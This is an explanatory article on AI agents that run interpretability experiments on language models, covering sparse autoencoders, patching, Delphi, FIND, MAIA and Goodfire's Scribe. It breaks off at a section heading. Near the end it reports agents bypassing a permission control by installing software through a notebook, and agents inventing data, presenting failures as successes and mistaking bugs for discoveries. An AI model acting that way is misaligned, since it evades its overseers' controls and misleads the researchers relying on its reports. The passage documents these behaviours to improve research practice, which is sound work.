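# Tool-using AI agents that investigate features and circuits in language models

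## Features, circuits and the tools an agent is given

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared it to turning a complicated binary back into readable source code. For years people did interpretability work by hand. They looked at what activated part of a model, guessed its function, ran an experiment and guessed again.

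Since 2024 researchers have also handed this work to language models. An *interpretability agent* is a language model that chooses and runs its own experiments on another model's internals, over several rounds. The model that does the agent's reasoning is the *backbone*, and the model under study is the *target model*. The *harness* is the software around the backbone, which passes it tools, runs its calls and returns the results. (The phrase "agentic interpretability" also has a different meaning: Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, use it for a model that helps a person understand it through conversation.)

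Researchers use these agents mostly to save labour. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that explaining how a model performs even one small task has typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time. There is also a great deal to explain. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to search a dictionary of 131,072 features for one layer of one model.

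### Inside a transformer

The target models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the *residual stream*. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and writes to it. The vector at one layer and one position is an *activation*.

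Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, read from the residual stream and write to it. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at the current and earlier tokens and writing to the current one. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and computes new values from what it reads there, using units called neurons, typically four for every dimension of the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are then converted into probabilities for the next token.

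A *component* here means one attention head or one MLP layer, and a *circuit* is the set of connected parts that together carry out a task. One much-studied circuit lets GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, finish a sentence such as "Anna and Tom sat down to eat, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna". This task is called indirect object identification. The circuit includes heads called "name movers", which copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

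### Features and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are a poor unit of study because most are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, compared random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features and found that the neurons typically fired in multiple unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and reuses each neuron for many concepts.

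A *feature* is a direction in a model's activations, and so a particular combination of many numbers, that tends to represent one recognisable thing. Most features do not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of the features that *Scaling Monosemanticity* sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

Researchers usually find features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, and Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, both set out the standard form. For an activation h, the encoder computes a list f with one number per feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

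f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The W terms are matrices and the b terms are constant offsets, all of which the SAE learns. Each column of W_dec is the direction d of one feature. Training minimises a loss with two parts, the error of the reconstruction and a penalty on the total amount of activation:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

In an invented example of this trade-off, activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "French", with direction (1, 0); "cooking", with direction (0, 1); and "French recipes", with direction (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with offsets of −4, −4 and −0.5. The decoder offset is zero and λ is 0.2. At some token of a French recipe, the activation is h = (3, 4). The encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1 for "French", 4 − 4 = 0 for "cooking" and (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) − 0.5 = 4.5 for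 "French recipes". After the ReLU, f = (0, 0, 4.5), so only "French recipes" is active. The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, the penalty is 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9, and the loss is 1.15.

The same activation can also be described as three units of "French" plus four of "cooking". This rebuilds (3, 4) exactly, but the penalty on seven units is 1.4, so the loss is higher. Training therefore favours "French recipes", although it is the less accurate description. This is one reason for caution about what a dictionary contains. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note that an SAE gives a sparse way to write the activations, but nothing in its training establishes that this is the only way. Sparsity also doesn't guarantee that each feature has one meaning, and Han and colleagues report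 that many SAE features still respond to several distinct patterns.

The penalty also makes activations too small. With "French recipes" alone, the loss is lowest at an activation of 4.9 rather than the accurate 5, because the penalty grows with the activation. Gemma Scope 2 uses a variant, the JumpReLU SAE, that avoids this. It sets any value below a learned threshold to zero, leaves values above the threshold unchanged, and penalises the number of active features instead of the size of their activations. With no encoder offsets and a threshold of 4.5, the raw values 3, 4 and 5 in the example become 0, 0 and 5. The reconstruction is then exact and the penalty is only 0.2.

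### Tools that read the model

The simplest evidence about a feature is a list of the passages in a large body of text that activate it most strongly. These *top activating examples* are quick to read and usually suggest an explanation, but they show only the top of the feature's activation range and depend on which text the researcher searched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top examples for single neurons led to conflicting interpretations in different datasets.

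Most published feature labels are *one-shot explanations*, which a language model writes in a single pass from activating examples, without experiments. These labels can be plausible but wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labeled as web development instructions that did not activate on new texts fitting the label. The feature was actually about the programming language Dart. Another feature was labeled as third-person singular verbs but actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

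Top examples also don't show what a feature does once it fires. This matters most for an *output-centric feature*, one that is better described by what it makes the model output next than by the text that activates it.

The *logit lens* works from the output side. It applies the model's last step, the unembedding, to an activation from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W_U · LN(h))

Here LN is the model's final normalisation, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is the next-token prediction the model would give if it stopped at that layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. In GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense or a wrong word of the right type, and later layers moved steadily towards the model's final prediction.

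The same post gives an example of what the lens misses. GPT-2 read two sentences that both used the phrase "when people say plasma", and it correctly predicted the second "plasma". Yet the word ranked poorly in the lens until the very last layers. Before then, the model must have kept some record of the word in a form that the lens does not translate. The lens can also overstate a token's importance. Lincroft and colleagues warn that a token ranked first at layer 10 may have no effect on the answer, because later layers can overwrite it.

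Attention heads allow a third kind of reading. At each position a head gives a weight to every token it can read from, and the table of these weights is its *attention pattern*. If a head always puts its weight on the preceding token, for example, one might guess that it copies something from there. But the pattern shows only where a head reads from, which is mathematically separate from what it reads and writes. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, add that the pattern does not settle whether the information is necessary for the prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this question to a dispute in papers from 2019 over whether attention explains a model's decisions. Heads also often put much of their weight on the marker at the start of the text, so Haklay and colleagues' tool drops that position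 and rescales the remaining weights.

### Tools that change the model

Top examples, the logit lens and attention patterns all supply correlational evidence, because they show that some quantity inside the model rises and falls with some property of the text or the output. Causal evidence requires changing only that quantity and finding that the output changes in the direction the claim predicts. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that this difference matters because an activation can contain information that the rest of the model never uses. Observation alone cannot distinguish this case from one where the information affects the output.

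*Ablation*, the most direct intervention, means switching off a part of the model and seeing what changes. Some researchers replace the part's activation with zeros, and others with its average over a dataset. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that both methods push the model into states it would never reach on real text, so the damage may come from the strange state rather than from losing the part. Ablation is also imprecise. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations encode that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Removing a part that handles any one of these may spoil the answer, and the result alone does not show which it was.

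*Activation patching* replaces a part's activation with the one it has on another prompt, which is more selective than switching the part off. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation overwritten by the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The researcher repeats this for every part of interest. The choice of the other prompt determines what the experiment tests. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the parts that track language, and pairing "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "The Colosseum is in the city of" would locate the parts that determine which fact the model retrieves.

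The direction of patching also matters. Patching an activation from a corrupted prompt into a normal run tests whether the part is necessary, by checking whether the behaviour breaks. Patching from the normal prompt into a corrupted run tests whether the part is sufficient, by checking whether the behaviour comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words into the answer. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, the test for necessity finds the head, the neuron and both words. The test for sufficiency finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone still leaves "Peace" missing.

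The results reverse when either of two parts can do the job alone, and real models contain such pairs. If a researcher ablates a name mover head in the indirect object circuit, a backup head that normally does little takes over the task, so the ablated head looks less important than it is. The compensation is usually partial (about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite), so some effect tends to remain visible. Still, seeing little change after ablating a part is weak evidence that the part does nothing. Patching results also hold only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

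The third intervention, *steering*, adds something instead of replacing it. While the target model writes, the researcher adds a feature's direction d to the activation, multiplied by a strength α:

h ← h + αd

In the invented example, steering towards "French" with α = 6 changes (3, 4) to (9, 4). When the SAE encodes the new activation, "French" rises from 0 to 9 − 4 = 5, as intended. But "French recipes" also rises, from 4.5 to 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.5 = 8.1, because its direction overlaps with that of "French". Real dictionaries show comparable spillover, though not necessarily for the same reason. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) steered one concept at a time in the small model Pythia-70M and measured the effect on the others. With every SAE, steering changed the intended concept but also significantly changed unrelated ones.

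Steering can therefore show that adding a direction changes the output, but not that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use, particularly when α is far larger than any activation the feature has on real text. A high α can also ruin the text, and almost any large addition changes the output, so Tan and colleagues compare each steered text with text produced by adding a random direction of the same length.

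Each of these tools examines one part, or a few, at a time. An *attribution graph* covers a whole computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its links show how much each feature contributed to the others and to the output. Such graphs usually depend on *transcoders*, sparse dictionaries that learn to reproduce what an MLP layer computes, whereas an SAE only reconstructs the activations at one place. McDougall and colleagues explain that the direct connection between two transcoder features is linear if the attention patterns are held fixed, so contributions add up. The graph shows candidate routes through an approximation of the target model, and confirming that the target model itself takes one of them still requires an ablation or steering experiment on that model.

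### How much a result supports

Joshi and colleagues sort these kinds of evidence with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual, in which evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Their example is a model refusing a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is *decodable* there, but the activations might only reflect something earlier in the model that drives refusal by another route. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening at that layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect would be the same on new prompts. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it complied with.

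Even a good automatic label for a feature provides only correlational evidence. It can predict which texts will activate the feature without showing what the feature does. Joshi and colleagues add that such labels can score well even on random structure. Interventions also rely on assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists three behind activation patching: the chosen components cover all the causal routes, patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the measured output reflects the property in question. Backup heads violate the second assumption. Most papers leave such assumptions unstated, which makes it hard to know when a causal claim has failed.

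The best agents that Tan and colleagues tested found features that were nearly as good as expert-chosen ones at distinguishing texts about a concept from similar texts, but far worse at steering the model. An agent that tests only how well a feature distinguishes texts can therefore submit one that has little effect on the model's output.

### Neuronpedia, Gemma Scope and TransformerLens

Almost every system uses the same three public resources, which is why so much of the work concerns the same few target models. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes an open source platform that combines a database with free tools. Each feature has a page with its top activating examples, the output tokens most associated with it and, often, an automatic explanation. Users can search more than 50 million entries, steer models and build attribution graphs. They can also do all of this from code, so an agent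 can query the site as easily as a person can. Users can run new text through a feature as well, which Neuronpedia made possible because top examples "can be misleading". Several studies use Neuronpedia's labels as a baseline for comparison with an agent's.

Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's collection of dictionaries for its open Gemma models, which saves researchers the considerable cost of training their own. The first release covered Gemma 2. Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million features. Google DeepMind is one of the main suppliers of dictionaries, but its team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

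TransformerLens is a programming library, originally written by Neel Nanda, that gives access to a model's activations while it runs. It places "hooks" at standard points in the network, where a few lines of code can record, replace or delete an activation. Earlier versions required a separate implementation of each model family, and support for new models lagged. Version 3.0, announced in April 2026 (Larson, *TransformerLens 3.0*), wraps the original model code instead and works with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

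### The agent's loop

With these resources, running any one experiment is fairly easy, but deciding which to run is harder, for people as well as agents. Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students, who had little difficulty posing questions and writing single prompts but struggled to design experiments that would support a general conclusion. An interpretability agent has to do this kind of planning.

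Most agents follow the same loop, whatever their tools. The agent observes some initial data, such as top activating examples, and proposes one or more hypotheses. It then designs a test whose result depends on which hypothesis is true, runs it through the harness, and keeps, revises or drops each hypothesis. It repeats this process until it is satisfied or reaches a limit, then reports an explanation. Repeating the loop can improve an explanation, as in an example from Han and colleagues. Neuronpedia labeled one feature in the model Qwen3-4B as detecting English negative contractions ending in "n't". Their system wrote test sentences containing "won't" and "don't", and the feature did not respond to either. The final explanation was that the feature detects the ending of "can't".

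Researchers give an agent its tools in one of two ways. One is a fixed menu of calls. Haklay and colleagues offer their agent four: the logit lens, activation patching, attention patterns, and a helper that lists the tokens of a prompt with their positions. The agent names a call and writes the prompts for it, and a separate program runs it. Tan and colleagues allow a single command, which accepts up to 64 texts and returns either the most active features or measurements for features the agent names. A menu makes runs easy to compare and leaves little room for coding errors, but it limits which experiments the agent can run. With Haklay and colleagues' four calls, for instance, the agent can patch a head's activation from another prompt but cannot steer the model.

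The other way is to let the agent write and run its own code, typically in a notebook with a library such as TransformerLens. The agent can then run any experiment it can think of, including combinations of steps that a fixed set of tools wouldn't support. It also has to make choices that those tools would have made for it, such as what replaces an ablated activation, which token position to patch and how to measure the effect. A bug in implementing any of these choices can produce a false result, so anyone relying on the agent's report has to check its code as well as its conclusion.

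## 2023 and 2024: from one-shot labels to agents that run experiments

### GPT-4 labels the neurons of GPT-2

Interpretability agents grew out of work on one-shot explanations. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 read the five excerpts with the highest activations, listed token by token with their activations, and wrote a short description. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of new excerpts. The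 label's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0.

Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, but called most of these neurons not very interesting. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons with a cheaper simulator, the average score was about 0.12. OpenAI also noted that the labels describe only the text that activates a neuron. A neuron that activates on full stops might be signalling that a capital letter comes next or counting sentences, and the same label would fit both.

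One of OpenAI's experiments already resembled an agent's loop. The team asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to a neuron's label, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the label. The revised labels scored higher. The long-term aim was for models to "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses" as a human researcher would.

Even a high score didn't guarantee an accurate label. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. The neurons activated on 64% of sentences containing something their label covered, and the labels covered only half of the text that activated the neurons. A neuron labeled "days of the week", for example, activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Within this group, a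 higher original score didn't predict a more accurate label (correlation −0.1).

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the scoring excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. They imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", as the label predicts. Only an excerpt containing "2001" would show that the label is wrong. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of finding one among five random excerpts is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

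Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels picked out neurons that affect the model's output. In one type of test, they patched activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's labels picked out had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

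Researchers have since largely moved from neurons to SAE features, which usually get better labels. Neuronpedia still has labels written with part of the old method, OpenAI's list of tokens and activations. Three different models used such a list to label one GPT-2 feature, and their labels all amount to "words about revision or change". Huang and colleagues thought such phrases too vague to rely on and suggested a formal language instead. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) later introduced one for features. Its descriptions were as accurate as ordinary labels, but shorter and more consistent.

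### Delphi: detection and fuzzing

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, developed the method that replaced OpenAI's pipeline for SAE features. It published a first version in July 2024, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues followed in October with a fuller study, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). The software is called Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe it as the current standard, although they judged 19 of 50 Delphi labels faulty.

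Delphi starts by collecting passages that activate each feature. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through the target model and recorded every non-zero activation. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% never activated on this sample, so they could not get a label. For each remaining feature, a language model called the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B) read 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Brackets marked the activating tokens, and a list after each passage gave their activation strengths.

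The choice of those 40 passages changes the label. Paulo and colleagues compared three options: the strongest activations, a random sample of all activations, and equal numbers from each tenth of the range of strengths. Labels from the strongest activations tended to be too narrow. For one feature they produced "the concept of a buffer", which missed weaker activations on words like "buff" and "Buffy". A label from the whole range included these and scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the narrow one. But a wide sample can hide the pattern. For a feature about food and leftovers, the explainer given random activations wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, against 0.89 for the label from the strongest activations. On average, labels from the two wider samples scored higher.

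Delphi then scores the label as a yes-or-no classifier, because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text and whether it activates matters more than how strongly. In *detection*, another language model, the scorer, reads the label and five passages in shuffled order, and predicts with a 1 or 0 whether the feature activates anywhere in each one. *Fuzzing* tests the label on individual tokens. The scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether all the marked tokens in each passage fit the label. In some passages the marked tokens activated the feature, and in others they did not.

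EleutherAI's first version used 50 activating passages for detection, five from each decile, and 20 random passages on which the feature was inactive. Because the groups differ in size, the score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages judged correctly + share of inactive passages judged correctly)

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of the 50 activating passages contain "don't stop" and 20 contain "won't stop", that none of the 20 random passages contains "stop", and that the scorer applies every label perfectly. The last column of the table shows the results if ten of the random passages were replaced with other uses of "stop", such as "bus stop".

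| Label | Activating passages correct | Random passages correct | Detection score | Score with ten "bus stop" passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" (true) | 50 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 30 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| the word "stop" (too broad) | 50 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Random passages therefore cannot distinguish the broad label from the true one. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage rarely contains the same word in a different context. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest drawing harder passages from features with similar directions.

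For fuzzing, EleutherAI used 70 activating passages, 50 with the right tokens marked and 20 with randomly chosen wrong ones. The label "the word 'stop'" scores 1.00 here too, since the scorer accepts every marked "stop" and rejects every other marked word. If all the activating passages happen to be about persistence, the label "text about persistence" gets a perfect score in detection. In fuzzing, however, the scorer can't tell from that label which word should be marked. If it accepts all 70 passages, it gets 50 of 50 right in the first group and 0 of 20 in the second, for an average score of 0.50.

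A label can also score high on fuzzing but low on detection. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that responds to words like "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because...". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because it describes the right kind of word but not enough of the context. They recommend using both scores. In their main tests they used 100 activating passages, ten per decile, and 100 inactive ones.

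With these larger sets, labels assigned to the wrong features had a median score of 0.51 on both tests, and real labels about 0.75. Fuzzing agreed with human ratings somewhat better than OpenAI's simulation did (rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.60), and detection did about as well as simulation (0.59). Both were also much cheaper than simulation. With Llama as the scorer, detection cost about $590 per 100,000 features, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation.

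### What a one-shot label cannot do

The explainer in Delphi sees 40 passages and cannot get more. If a feature seems to respond to "stop" only after a negation, the explainer cannot test this with a phrase like "bus stop". To measure how often labels fail this kind of check, EleutherAI had a model write ten sentences to fit each of 300 labels. For a significant fraction of the labels, the new sentences did not activate the feature.

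Weak activations pose a similar problem. An explainer that sees 40 passages sampled from every decile gets only four from each, and Paulo and colleagues found that even labels written from wide samples were less accurate on weaker activations. A person who noticed something odd among the weak activations could pull up a hundred more examples and look for a second pattern, but a one-shot explainer has to ignore the oddity or broaden the label to cover it.

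A one-shot explainer also can't test how a feature affects the model's output. EleutherAI found a feature in the small model Pythia that activated on unrelated function words and punctuation. The tokens it promoted most were "her", "she" and "herself", so its role was to make feminine pronouns more likely. The explainer got the right idea when its prompt included a list of promoted tokens, but that list is only a logit-lens estimate. Testing the idea would require changing the feature's activation and seeing whether more pronouns appear. A correct label would also score poorly on detection, which only measures how well the label predicts which passages activate the feature.

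Paulo and colleagues therefore added an *intervention score*. The target model writes text twice from the same prompt, once normally and once while the researchers intervene on the feature, and the scorer estimates how likely the label is given each text:

S = average of [log p(label | text with intervention) − log p(label | normal text)]

A positive S means the intervention pushed the text towards what the label describes. Comparisons are fair only between interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough one can force the same output every time, and that output is easy to describe. On Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Many features in that model that had seemed uninterpretable from their activating text made sense from their effects.

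Agents can run all of these checks in one investigation, but it is less clear whether this improves their labels. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports an improvement over one-shot labels, while Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent only matched Delphi's scores.

### FIND: agents tested on known answers

Before Delphi existed, researchers had begun testing agents that chose their own experiments. It is hard to measure how well such agents work on a real network because nobody knows the right answer, so Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 functions for *FIND*. An agent could run a function on any input and read the output, but could not see the code.

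A thousand of the functions work on numbers and a thousand on strings of letters, and many have complications that make them harder to identify. A numeric function, for example, might have random noise added or behave differently between two particular values. The rest imitate parts of a language model. Some return a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly a word relates to a hidden concept, or to either of two concepts. Others apply a rule with a hidden exception, for example mapping countries to capitals but returning "undefined" for every country in Asia. A language model, Vicuna-13B, computed the outputs of this last group by following hidden instructions.

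In one run, an agent built on GPT-4 tested a function whose hidden concept was road transport. It started with six everyday words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. A second batch included "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001). The agent guessed that the concept was transport and tried "train" (0.13), "bus" (0.98) and "boat" (0.0004), then "motorcycle", "helicopter" and "submarine". It concluded that the function selected for ground vehicles and did not respond to air or water transport.

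Schwettmann and colleagues graded the answers in two ways. For numbers and strings, the agent wrote code that had to reproduce the function's outputs, closely for numbers and exactly for strings. For strings, concepts and relations, a separate model read the agent's description and chose which of three examples matched it, so random guessing would succeed 33% of the time. The table shows GPT-4's success rates. In two conditions, GPT-4 started with a fixed set of ten examples, two of them related to the function, and in one of those conditions it could not run its own experiments.

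| Function type and test | Agent alone | Examples, no experiments | Examples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, code | 33% | – | – |
| Strings, code | 23% | – | – |
| Strings, description | 82% | – | – |
| Concepts, description | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Relations, description | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Overall, the best agent adequately described 52% of the functions. Scores on strings ranged from 23% to 82% depending on the grading method, since an approximate description is often enough to pick out the right example but not to produce correct code.

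Experiments alone were not enough to identify concepts, because the agent tended to start with simple words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. Giving the agent ten examples fixed this, and further experiments then did not improve GPT-4's score. But for relations, further experiments raised the score from 74% to 92%. This fits the idea that experiments matter most when a function has exceptions that a fixed list of examples may miss.

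The agents also made mistakes that more data would not have prevented. In one numeric task, GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and found that the output fell from 9.7 to 0.7 between about 4 and 8, but its final answer placed the drop between −6 and 0. Llama-2, the weakest model tested, often made up a function's outputs without running it.

These success rates are for 2023 models, and the models behind today's agents are far more capable. FIND's functions are also easier to study than features in a real model, because each has a definite rule that someone wrote down.

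### MAIA: the tools and the loop

Later language-model agents took their design from work on vision models. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent built on GPT-4V that writes Python programs for a harness to run. One set of functions in the harness runs the part of the model under study, such as a single neuron, on any images. The other finds the images that activate it most, generates or edits images, and logs results. MAIA usually starts with the top activating images, forms a hypothesis and tests it, for instance by adding antelope horns to a picture of a horse. To limit confirmation bias, it can ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has not been given the hypothesis, to describe the images. MAIA's labels predicted neurons' behaviour better than one-shot labels and often as well as those of human experts, but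 people still had to stop it from favouring its own hypothesis or drawing conclusions from a few images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that can write free-form code and reuse variables from earlier experiments. MAIA's basic design was still in use in October 2026, when *AnyBottle* (2026) ran an agent with a version of MAIA's prompts and tools and told it to conclude after 25 rounds.

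## 2025 to early 2026: coding agents run experiments, and their reports need checking

MAIA's harness was written for interpretability and offered operations chosen by its designers. By 2025 researchers could start from a general coding agent instead, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI. In these programs a language model reads files, writes code, runs it and fixes what fails. Interpretability experiments are also code, so a researcher could give such an agent a target model and a question in plain English. In a 2025 conference talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan called the field a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and computing power, toolkits already exist, and interventions such as ablation can test many of the claims.

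### A live notebook

*You and Your Research Agent* (2025), by Mark Bissell, Michael Byun and Daniel Balsam, describes several months of this practice at Goodfire, an interpretability company whose own agent is called Scribe. According to the article, companies had built coding agents mainly for software development, which offered more training data, customers and benchmarks than research did. Good software should last and be easy to maintain, whereas an experiment should lead to a valid conclusion.

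The article's main recommendation is to connect the agent to a live Jupyter notebook, a document made of blocks of code, called cells, with each cell's results underneath. A running process keeps loaded models and data in memory between cells. Without a notebook, a coding agent usually writes a script and runs it from start to finish. If the script spends several minutes loading a model and then stops at a trivial error, the agent has to fix the error and load the model again. In a notebook, it fixes and reruns one cell. Goodfire's tool also sends each cell's output to the agent, including error messages and images, so the agent can look at a plot before choosing the next experiment.

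Notebooks also make agents' work easier to follow. Agents working with scripts tended to produce near-copies with names like "run_analysis_new.py" and "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py", along with scattered image files. A notebook keeps an experiment's code, results and notes together, and Scribe labels each notebook with the time and a short description. Clear records matter because, in Goodfire's experience, the time people need to check results is the main limit on how many experiments agents can usefully run.

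The drawback is that code run inside the notebook bypasses the controls that normally make coding agents ask permission for risky commands. Goodfire saw agents try to install software from the command line, get blocked, and then install it through the notebook. This setup therefore needs added security checks or an isolated environment.

Goodfire describes four investigations, only one of them on a language model. In that one, Scribe looked for the sets of neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi, and tested how redundantly the model stores the digits. The most striking result came from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Goodfire gave Scribe an SAE for Evo 2 and the *E. coli* genome, and asked it to find interesting features. One feature it reported activates on ribosomal RNA genes, and human researchers had already described it in the Evo 2 preprint. In the other two, Scribe found a direction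 in a vision model's weights that researchers could remove to reduce memorisation, and steered an image generator between frowning and smiling faces. Goodfire picked these examples and gives no success rate, so they show what an agent can do on a good run.

### Errors in agents' reports

A software developer can write tests that check whether a program gives the right results, and a coding agent can revise the program until it passes. An experiment rarely has such a test. The agent has to judge when to accept a negative result and when a positive one looks too good to be true. Goodfire found that agents leaned towards optimism, and it names three forms of this:

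- *Shortcutting* means cutting corners to produce a finished result. An agent that couldn't download a dataset, for example, might invent data and plot the trend it expected to see.
- *P-hacking* means presenting a failure as a success. Agents described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", or built a write-up around the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result.
- *"Eureka"-ing* means mistaking a bug for a discovery, such as accepting 100% accuracy at face value.

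Reading the code should reveal invented data, and reading the full results should reveal selective reporting. A bug that inflates a score is harder to catch, because a reader can read both and miss it unless they are suspicious enough to look for it.

To address this, Goodfire uses a second model as a critic. The critic can review a finished experiment, watch a running one and intervene, or answer a researcher's questions about an experiment. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire also suggests giving several agents the same open question, since they tend to try different approaches, and counts agreement between them as replication. But copies of one model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups.

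Goodfire released the notebook tool and a set of interpretability tasks for agents, including circuit discovery. It later turned its internal agents into a product called Silico, which costs $1,000 a month. Balsam says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* (2026) that a user should feel like a professor supervising a hundred graduate students, and that the user can inspect the code behind each result.

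### Claude improves sparse autoencoders

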